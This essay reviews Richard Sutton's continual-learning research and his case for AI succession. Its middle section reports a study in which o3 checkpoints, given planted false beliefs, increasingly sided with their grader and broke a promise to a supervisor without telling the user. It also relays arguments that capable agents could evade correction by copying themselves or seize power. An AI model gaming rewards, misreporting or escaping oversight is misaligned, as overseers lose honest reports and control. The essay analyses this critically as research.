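Ordinary training starts with random weights and then uses backpropagation to work out how to change each one to reduce the error. The team's remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps adding a little of the original randomness. The algorithm rates each unit by the size of its output times the total size of its outgoing weights, averaged over recent updates. Every so often, it gives the lowest-rated unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so that the new unit doesn't disturb what the network already does. The new unit's rating starts at zero, so the algorithm exempts it from replacement for a while. In one experiment, the algorithm replaced about one unit in a layer of 512 every 200 updates.

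This worked best on Continual ImageNet, and the networks showed no sign of losing plasticity. But the paper's abstract goes too far in concluding that only methods that keep injecting diversity can preserve plasticity indefinitely. L2 regularization, an old technique that shrinks the weights slightly at each step, adds no randomness, yet it kept a network improving over at least 5,000 tasks, though it did less well than continual backpropagation on the ant. The networks were also small by current standards. A systematic study of LLMs would have cost too much, so these results don't show how soon an LLM would lose plasticity.

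According to Sequoia Capital, Sutton says that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation. The *Nature* paper doesn't show this. In its other image experiment, which added new classes over time, the team kept training on the old classes so it could study plasticity instead of forgetting. Replacing little-used units might even make forgetting worse. The method rates units mostly on the last few hundred updates, so a unit that the delivery robot needs only during the annual fire drill would look useless for the rest of the year.

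### The big world hypothesis

Sutton bases his claim that nobody can teach an agent everything in advance on what he and Javed call the big world hypothesis: the world is always massively more complex than any agent in it, if only because it contains many other agents. An agent therefore has to rely on approximations. An agent with a fixed approximation must spread its limited capacity over everything it might meet, while one that keeps learning can fit its approximation to the part of the world it is in. The delivery robot, for example, only needs to know the office building where it works this year.

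This is a good argument for adapting, but it doesn't show that an agent must adapt by changing its weights. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) explicitly counts adapting in context as a way of learning from experience, which is more generous to LLMs than Sutton's later complaint about them. His insistence on changing the weights is more persuasive for skills such as balance, which are hard to write down.

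### OaK: an agent that sets its own subproblems

OaK stands for Options and Knowledge, and step 11 of the Alberta Plan is an early version of it. An option is a way of behaving plus a rule for when to stop, such as going to the lift and stopping once inside. In OaK, the agent creates its own options.

Suppose the delivery robot's perception has developed a feature that is high whenever the robot is in the lift, and the agent ranks it as useful. The agent then sets itself the subproblem of maximising its usual reward plus a bonus of 4 for ending up in the lift. It still loses 1 a minute, so a three-minute trip to the lift is worth 1 overall, while a six-minute trip isn't worth making. Sutton and colleagues call this a "reward-respecting" subtask because the agent can't ignore its usual reward while pursuing the bonus. The robot learns by trial and error how to reach the lift and when to stop,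 and this is its new option.

Next, the agent learns a model of the option, which predicts where the robot will be when the option ends and how much ordinary reward it will have received on the way. From the mailroom, the model might predict that the robot will be in the lift, having lost 3. The robot can now plan a delivery to the fifth floor in a few large steps, without predicting every turn of its wheels. It loses 3 reaching the lift and 2 on the rest of the trip, then gains 10 for the delivery, for a total of 5. Going up the ramp takes seven minutes, so that route is worth only 3, and the robot chooses the lift. The bonus is not part of this calculation, because its only purpose was to make the agent learn the option.

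If the lift breaks down, the agent corrects its model and plans to use the ramp instead. OaK also tracks how useful each feature, subproblem, option and model has been. If the lift option never helps with planning, the agent eventually deletes it and tries another.

OaK as a whole was still a design when Sutton presented it in 2025. He said that some parts would be finished if continual deep learning and meta-learning (learning how to learn) worked, and that for another part he had lots of ideas but no specific proposal. Several of the ingredients work separately. Temporal-difference learning succeeded in backgammon decades ago, MuZero planned with a learned model, and continual backpropagation has worked in small networks. No one has yet demonstrated a single agent that combines them and keeps creating useful abstractions for a long time in a complicated world. Researchers are still building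 basic tests for such agents. For example, *Forager* (Tang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) offers a lightweight test in which the agent sees only part of its world.

### Who is building these agents

DeepMind closed its Alberta office in January 2023. That June, Golob (2023) reported in *AI pioneer Richard Sutton announces new venture Open Mind Research* that Sutton was starting a non-profit to work on the Alberta Plan. Sutton and Javed later worked at Keen Technologies, virtual-reality pioneer John Carmack's AI company, and left in July 2026 to found Oak Lab. BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* describes the lab's "holy grail" as an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans on 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses. Its algorithms are supposed to learn from each experience as it comes, without storing or replaying data. The lab had no agent to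 show when it launched.

David Silver, Sutton's co-author on *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, is his former student and led the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero. He has left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence. According to *Era of Experience* (2026), a blog post about the company, its first funding round reportedly raised about one billion dollars.

These researchers agree that agents should learn mainly from experience, but they disagree on how much has to change first. Silver and Sutton wrote in 2025 that existing technology, with the right algorithms, was already a strong enough foundation. When Sutton announced Oak Lab a year later, he called current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient" and said they needed "fundamentally new ideas". In the 2025 paper, Silver and Sutton are also comfortable with starting from human knowledge. One of their main examples is AlphaProof, which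 began with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated a hundred million more.

Working on this programme doesn't commit anyone to Sutton's views on succession. The Alberta Plan says that more far-sighted and complex intelligence will be good for the world overall, which is a much weaker claim. Silver has said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes acknowledges this in *The era of experience has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), a critical reply to the 2025 paper.

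### Rewards that people can correct

An agent that maximises reward is only as safe as its reward. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has long argued against giving machines a fixed objective, because people can't list everything they care about and a capable machine may sacrifice whatever they leave out. The machine also has a reason to resist being switched off, since it couldn't then achieve its objective. Russell would prefer machines that are uncertain about what people want and keep learning it from how people behave.

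Silver and Sutton propose a reward that can change and that depends on results in the world, because an expert who judges an action in advance may not recognise an idea better than their own. Someone who has eaten a cake, for example, can judge the recipe better than an expert who has only read it. For a user who wants to get fitter, the reward might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken. A neural network would choose and combine these signals, and the user's feedback would adjust the network. The agent would maximise the current reward, while a slower process changed that reward to increase the user's satisfaction. If an agent were making too many paperclips, people's concern would change its reward before it used up the Earth's resources. Silver and Sutton admit that this doesn't guarantee perfect alignment, and that agents acting alone for long periods give people fewer chances to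 intervene.

This answers part of Russell's objection. But the agent still has no uncertainty about its current reward, and it can influence the user's satisfaction by honest or dishonest means.

Byrnes agrees with Silver and Sutton that such agents are coming. He argues that adjusting the reward won't help if every available reward is dangerous. An agent that maximised measures of its user's fitness might, if it could, force that person to exercise forever on pain of death. Byrnes says that letting a network mix a hundred such measures only creates "a 100-dimensional snake pit". Rewarding only short-term results might be safer, but it would give up the long-term planning that makes these agents attractive.

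He expects trial and error to keep working for a while. If a program in a boat-racing game scores points by driving in circles, its programmers can see the problem and fix the reward. But a good enough planner will treat the programmers' ability to correct it as an obstacle. It could behave well until it had copied itself somewhere they couldn't reach. The main disagreement is over whether people will become concerned while they can still do something about it, as Silver and Sutton's paperclip example assumes.

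Byrnes also thinks that pretraining gives LLMs a protection these agents would lack, because it leads a model to imitate people, who are often kind. An agent that learned from experience would learn facts about kindness, but it would have no reason to be kind unless its reward gave it one. Human social drives do this for people, but nobody knows how to write them as a reward function. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes adds that programmers write reward functions in code, not in natural language. This is less of a problem for Silver and Sutton, whose reward network could take the user's words as input, although an agent might then learn to fool the network.

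Byrnes hasn't proved that every mixture of signals is dangerous, and he thinks a safe reward function probably exists. But Silver and Sutton have only sketched an approach, which isn't enough to show that an agent would let people correct it.

### Evidence from OpenAI's o3

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) looks for a related problem in LLMs. The team came from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. They wanted to know whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to do what its developers intend or to get high scores from its grader, the automated process that evaluates its work. A model that has learned either one behaves identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

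To separate them, the team gave models false beliefs. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the grader preferred one style of code and OpenAI's leadership preferred another. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If both copies follow the grader's preference, the model is seeking reward.

The team applied this method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a single reinforcement learning run without safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader, whether the documents set it against the leadership, users or a fictional EU law. The results changed much less over the run when the documents set two of the other authorities against each other.

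A further test involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, and then found that it needed the tool to finish its task. One set of documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task while the leadership wanted honesty, and the other set said the reverse. The models broke their promise at these rates:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
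|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The team also tested two models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks by editing the tests. On one feature of coding style, this training raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model.

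The o3 results come from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks. The invented documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways. Because o3 is an LLM that first learned from human text, its results are only indirect evidence about the agents Sutton wants. Still, an agent that hadn't learned from human text would depend even more on its reward.

Both sides can find support in the table. When the late version believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it broke its promise less often than the early version. More reinforcement learning seems to have made the model easier to steer through its reward, which Silver and Sutton's proposal requires. But when the late version believed that lying would be rewarded, it usually lied, even though the documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In one transcript the team selected, the model recalled the leadership's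 view, broke its promise anyway and didn't tell the user. A user who saw only the finished work might well report being satisfied, and the reward would then adapt in the wrong direction.

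## The case for AI succession and its critics

Sutton makes two claims about what will happen once AI goes well beyond people. He thinks that succession, the passing of power and leadership from present-day humans to AI or to humans augmented by it, is inevitable. He also thinks that people should welcome it. In September 2025 he gave Patel a four-part argument for inevitability:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single dominant point of view, and there is no consensus about how the world should be run.
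2. Researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level, and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Sutton said these four steps "seem clear and sure to happen", and Patel accepted them all. Sutton had presented the same steps in Shanghai earlier that month as tenets of realistic forecasting, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025).

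Sutton's conclusion is broader than it sounds, because the successors could also be "AI-enabled, augmented humans". Amii's *Richard Sutton’s AI Week Keynote* (2022) already included this idea when it described the goal as understanding intelligence well enough to "create (or become)" more intelligent beings. Succession could therefore mean a world where everyone's grandchildren have much better memories, or a world with no people in it. This breadth makes the conclusion more likely to be true but much less informative.

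The philosopher Émile Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, separates people who want new AIs to replace us from people who want to become the successors themselves, by enhancing their bodies or uploading their minds. Torres thinks the distinction matters less than it seems, and expects ordinary humans to die out either way because they would use up resources and contribute nothing their successors needed. That assumes the successors would keep only what was useful to them. People protect pandas, which are not useful, but have also taken most of the pandas' habitat.

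### Would everyone have to agree?

Countries can restrain a technology without a world government. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but only nine of the many countries that could have built nuclear weapons have them. Restraint can work if the countries that control the key ingredients agree to it and can catch and deter cheats.

Sutton has a good reply, which is that his claim is about what happens eventually. An agreement would have to hold indefinitely, because developers would need to succeed only once. If an agreement had a 5% chance of collapsing in any decade, it would have about a 36% chance of lasting 200 years. But even an agreement that eventually failed could matter a great deal, because 200 years would give people a long time to decide what kind of successor they wanted, if any.

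For now, the key ingredient is computation, which the most capable models need in huge quantities. Sutton's own research could change this. If Oak Lab built a mind that ran on 20 watts, and the method spread, no treaty could control it by counting chips. Sutton said in a July 2026 interview that Oak Lab will need to protect some inventions for a while, but that no technical secret stays locked up for long (Jin [金], 2026, *重磅｜对话强化学习之父萨顿*). He believes that sharing knowledge openly spreads its benefits and lowers the risk of misuse. He may be right, but if Oak Lab succeeded, his premise that AI is ungovernable would also become truer than it is today.

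Belief in inevitability can have a similar effect. *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (Park and Tegmark, 2023) models a conflict between a movement that wants AI to assist people and a movement that wants AI to replace them. The two sides fight a series of battles, and a side does worse if it has split into factions. Suppose the replacement side is twice as strong but has split into four factions. The paper's formula gives the other side a 52% chance of winning the conflict if it is united, 33% if it splits in two, and 6% if it splits in four.

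Suppose there are two pro-human factions, each of which values victory at 100 and would lose 10 by uniting. Uniting raises their chance of winning from 33% to 52%, which is worth about 18 to each, so they unite. But if they wrongly believe that their opponents are twenty times as strong, they will expect to gain only about 0.1 and stay apart. These numbers are invented, and no such model can settle whether Sutton is right. But the example gives a reason to be careful about telling people that resistance is hopeless, since some of them will act on that claim.

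*On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* makes the simplest objection. It supports Sutton's wish to steer towards good futures, but rejects his assumption that humans can never coordinate. The history of nuclear weapons suggests that a long delay is possible, though a permanent ban is unlikely. Sutton's premise therefore supports the conclusion that succession will probably happen eventually, but not that it is inevitable.

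### How soon?

The claims that researchers will figure out intelligence and then surpass the human level are easier to accept, especially with no deadline. Sutton's estimates of when this will happen have varied. In June 2025 he compared AI development to a marathon and suggested that superintelligent agents would take several decades, and agents that could design and replicate without prompting even longer, according to NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025). In the July 2026 interview he gave a median of 2040, but possibly as early as 2030 or as late as 2060.

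These estimates may not conflict. According to Jin, Sutton presented 2040 as the industry's estimate for the arrival of general intelligence, which could come well before superintelligence. Still, anyone planning for succession would want to know which estimate to believe, because several decades might be long enough to build new institutions, whereas 2030 is only about four years away.

### Does intelligence bring power?

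Power comes from ownership, force and allies as well as intelligence, and the cleverest people seldom run countries. Sutton himself told Patel that most of humanity has no influence over who controls the atom bombs, and the reason is clearly not that most people are stupid. An AI could be far more intelligent than the directors of the company that owns it, and they could still keep its earnings and switch it off.

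AI might escape human control, which is a serious worry because a safe reward is hard to specify. But in an interview with Rob Wiblin, the computer scientist David Duvenaud argues that people could lose power through ordinary competition even if every AI stayed loyal to its owner. If one company's managers check every decision and its rival lets AI decide in seconds, the careful company may go out of business. Duvenaud applies the same reasoning to governments. He considers liberal democracy a historical aberration that emerged because states needed educated, free citizens to compete economically and militarily. Once AI can do the work and the fighting, states will no longer have that reason to keep their citizens free.

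The change could look dull from inside an office. In the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Are humans becoming obsolete?*, Duvenaud imagines companies freezing hiring because next year's AI workers will be better, while the remaining employees spend more and more of the day accepting suggestions from charming AI assistants.

This is a better argument for Sutton's premise than his own, which asserted that power would flow to the most intelligent agents without explaining how. But it makes the result depend on the rules of competition, which governments can change. Many already forbid companies to gain an advantage by employing children. The argument also doesn't settle who ends up with the power. As long as owners can still overrule their machines, power has passed from workers and voters to owners, which is alarming but isn't AI succession.

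### Toronto and Shanghai, 2023

Sutton had been making the moral case for some time. Rifat reports in *What is the future of AI alignment?* that at a conference in Toronto in June 2023, Sutton called it arrogant to presume that human goals are the best ones. Sutton argued that keeping powerful AIs as slaves would be unethical, and warned that AIs held in an inferior position might eventually assert themselves as our successors.

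Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google agreed with much of this but objected to the common view that equates intelligence with dominance. He thinks this view distorts the debate about extinction, because history has "virtually zero instances" of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. Sutton agreed and said he was looking for approaches that avoid dominance.

Agüera y Arcas's claim is reassuring only if it depends on the word "exterminating". Humans have wiped out many species, usually by hunting them or taking their land, and rarely on purpose. Sutton later suggested to Patel that we might be like the Neanderthals, who he said gave rise to *Homo sapiens*. But Neanderthals were mostly our cousins, and they disappeared after modern humans spread into their territory. Nobody knows whether they were less intelligent, but the comparison doesn't help Sutton's case.

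His agreement with Agüera y Arcas also fits awkwardly with the premise that the most intelligent gain power. He could say that an agent can have power without dominating anyone, but then he needs to explain what would stop it from dominating others. According to Rifat, the speakers also agreed that history is full of unforeseen downturns, so culture and individual decisions can matter. It is difficult to believe this and also believe that succession is certain.

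In July 2023 Sutton gave a keynote called "AI Succession" at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. Its starkest lines about human displacement come from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who regarded intelligent machines as humanity's children. Moravec wrote in the late 1990s that they "could displace us from existence" and that people should bow out when they can no longer contribute. Critics sometimes attribute the displacement line to Sutton. He bears some responsibility for it because he used it to support his case, but his own advice was to prepare for succession and not resist it.

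Sutton was more reassuring in 2026, when Alfred Lin of Sequoia Capital asked him whether humans would become irrelevant if Oak Lab succeeded. He answered, "I don't think that's true at all." He expects the world to become more exciting and interesting for people, with many AI minds sharing a single design. This is consistent with the four-part argument, because people can matter without being in charge. Grandparents, for example, often matter a great deal to a family whose business they no longer run. But that depends on the family's affection for them, and Sutton hasn't explained why AIs would feel affection for people.

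### Why welcome it?

Even if succession is inevitable, it could still be terrible, just as few people conclude that death is good because everybody dies. Sutton told Patel that succession could have bad outcomes as well as good ones, which is hard to reconcile with the "unalloyed good" he had promised in Singapore three months earlier. If bad successors are possible, he needs to show that the likely ones are good, or at least explain how people could tell whether they are.

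Sutton's broadest argument starts with the history of the universe. In his account, dust formed stars, stars made planets, and planets gave rise to life. People, animals and plants are all replicators, meaning they can make copies without understanding what they copy. Parents, for example, make intelligent beings without knowing how intelligence works. Designers would understand the minds they made, so they could change them much faster, and those minds could then design others. Sutton thinks we should be proud of starting this stage, and he put "The Age of Design" in the title of his first large public talk after the Turing Award, according to Amii's *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025).

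A new stage isn't necessarily an improvement. The argument also conflicts with "The Bitter Lesson", which says that the contents of minds are too complex to design, so researchers should build only the methods by which an agent learns. The makers of such an agent would understand its learning algorithm but, like parents, might not understand what it had come to know or want.

Sutton welcomes that comparison. He says we can choose to see AIs as our offspring and celebrate their achievements, or choose to be horrified. Patel replies that kinship isn't enough, because the Nazis were human too, and anyone who learned that the next generation would be Nazis would worry about handing over power to them.

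Sutton answered that attitudes to change depend on how good people think things are now. He thinks they are "pretty bad", and that humanity's record is far from perfect. Patel pointed out that a Russian fed up with the tsar would still have wanted to know what kind of change the Bolsheviks offered before supporting them. This objection to the argument from humanity's record seems decisive to me, because a bad record is a reason to want something better but isn't evidence that AI would be better. The record might even count against succession, since humans will be the ones building the successors.

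Sutton also warned against humans feeling entitled to always have things their way because they were here first. He finds it "kind of aggressive" to insist that the whole future go the way one person wants, and would prefer people to concentrate on their families and other local goals. But building a successor to humanity is not a local goal. If it's aggressive to impose one vision of the future on everyone, that must apply to the people creating superintelligence as well as to those who would stop them.

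Patel suggested treating AI as good parents treat children. He said parents shouldn't plan for a daughter to run Intel, but they can teach her to be honest and to refuse to do harm. Sutton asked whether any values are universal. Patel didn't think so, but said people can still give their children a good education. Sutton largely agreed, and one of his projects now takes a similar approach. Jin describes a "robot kindergarten" in Beijing, run by Sutton's non-profit with a Chinese company, where sturdy robots will learn by trial and error for months at a time. The hope is to raise them until they can join and serve human society.

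### Cooperation without a central authority

Sutton thinks the politics of AI should resemble the politics of people. *The future of AI* (Sutton, 2026), the abstract of a talk at UCLA, opposes centralised control based on fear and calls for decentralised cooperation. In Singapore he said that "so many calls for safety are really calls for centralised control", and that a central authority might turn authoritarian or slow everything down. He called cooperation the source of all that is good in the world. He also wants to change the world AIs live in instead of the AIs themselves, because agents that grow up where cooperation doesn't benefit them won't cooperate.

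In Toronto he applied this to how people should treat AIs. He argued that humans manage to live together with different goals, so AIs might too, and some of them could be more like citizens than tools. He did not mean all AI systems, and gave self-driving cars as an exception.

His fear of central power is reasonable. An authority that could stop anyone from building a forbidden AI would need to watch a great many people, and it could misuse what it saw. But decentralised cooperation works best between parties who need each other or can hurt each other. Suppose an AI gains 5 a year from trading with people, and values each year's gain at 90% of the previous year's. All its future trade is then worth 50, so it would do better to seize people's resources if the net gain were more than 50. As the AI becomes more capable, it can gain more by seizing resources, and people become less able to punish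 it. Sutton's fourth premise implies this growing imbalance, so his forecast undermines his case for decentralised cooperation unless AIs care about people for their own sake.

Citizenship raises another problem, because software is easy to copy. If one AI citizen has a vote, somebody has to decide how many votes a million copies have. In a different context, Sutton told Patel that an AI might send out copies of itself to learn things and then absorb what they had learned. He said this would be dangerous, because the new material could contain viruses or "hidden goals" that would take over the AI's mind. If an AI should be this wary of a copy of itself, people have at least as much reason to be wary of giving an AI a share of their government.

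### Can people refuse?

Near the end of the interview, Sutton told Patel that change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people", and called this a very important point. The principle is attractive but ambiguous. It could mean that nobody has to accept a brain implant or take orders from a machine, so people could refuse augmentation for themselves while others went ahead, much as the Amish do without cars. Or it could mean that people have a say in whether power passes to AI at all.

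Sutton can offer individuals a choice about succession without contradicting himself, but he can't offer society one, because if succession is inevitable, a majority that votes against it will get it anyway. By his own argument, individuals who refused would lose resources and power to those who accepted, and could go on refusing only as long as their successors let them.

In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes meeting an employee of a leading AI laboratory who expected AI to rule humanity permanently. He said he would prefer a different outcome, but that "we cannot stop at this point". Teslo asks where the consent of most of humanity comes into such a plan. The employee was helping to build this AI, so his belief that it was inevitable excused a choice he was still making. In *AI: What If We Succeed?*, Stuart Russell mentions that some people think the planet would be better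 off with AI in place of humans. He disagrees, and adds that "we could take a vote on that". He seems to have been joking, but a voluntary succession would require something like a vote.

### Worthy successors

Dan Faggella, who runs an AI research firm, avoids some of these difficulties by attaching conditions. He wants humanity to hand over the future only to a "worthy successor", an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly let it decide what comes next. *AI After Us* (Wright, 2026), a recorded conversation with Faggella, covers two traits such a successor should have and the kinds of succession to avoid. Faggella thinks a worthy successor must be conscious and must keep expanding what he calls "potentia", roughly the range of powers and ways of being open to living things. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) notes that he explicitly opposes human torment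 and destruction, but his position still allows digital species to replace humanity as we know it.

Faggella's position is better than Sutton's in one important way, because it could give people a reason to reject an AI successor. A superintelligence with no inner experience would fail his test even if it filled the galaxy with machines, whereas it would seem to be a triumph by Sutton's stages of the universe. But Faggella's test is hard to apply, because nobody knows how to check whether an AI is conscious, and a system that wanted power would have every reason to act as though it were.

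Opponents of successionism on the forum LessWrong also distrust words like "potentia". They argue that most people would refuse to replace a forest with plastic plants and drones, even if these were greener, smelled better and sang more beautifully, because no list of a forest's good qualities captures everything people love about it. A list of what is good about human life would also be incomplete, and maximizing one item on it can have absurd results. For example, the most complex sequence of symbols, by one standard mathematical measure, is random noise.

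The best reply is that plastic plants are a bad replacement. Many American forests have grown back after logging with smaller trees and fewer species than the originals, and few people would object to a forest with giant trees, more wildlife and no ticks. Similarly, people who had known a wise and kind AI for years might prefer it to themselves as an heir, for ordinary reasons. Supporters of succession can also argue that if humans may defend their place without having to justify it, as some critics say, AIs could say the same about theirs, and they might be stronger.

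One argument against succession is meant to persuade even people with no special attachment to humans. If all ants were replaced with ants as clever as pigeons but with no instinct to dig nests or look after their young, the new ants would soon die out, and no ordinary ants would be left to take over. Evolution has had billions of years to equip living things to last, and an AI that displaced humanity might lack something essential that nobody had thought to include. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because a superintelligence would be much better than a pigeon at noticing what it lacked. Its makers could also keep humans around as a precaution, without leaving them in charge. But if the flaw were in what the AI wanted, the AI would see nothing to fix, and the humans could help only if they still had the power to overrule it.
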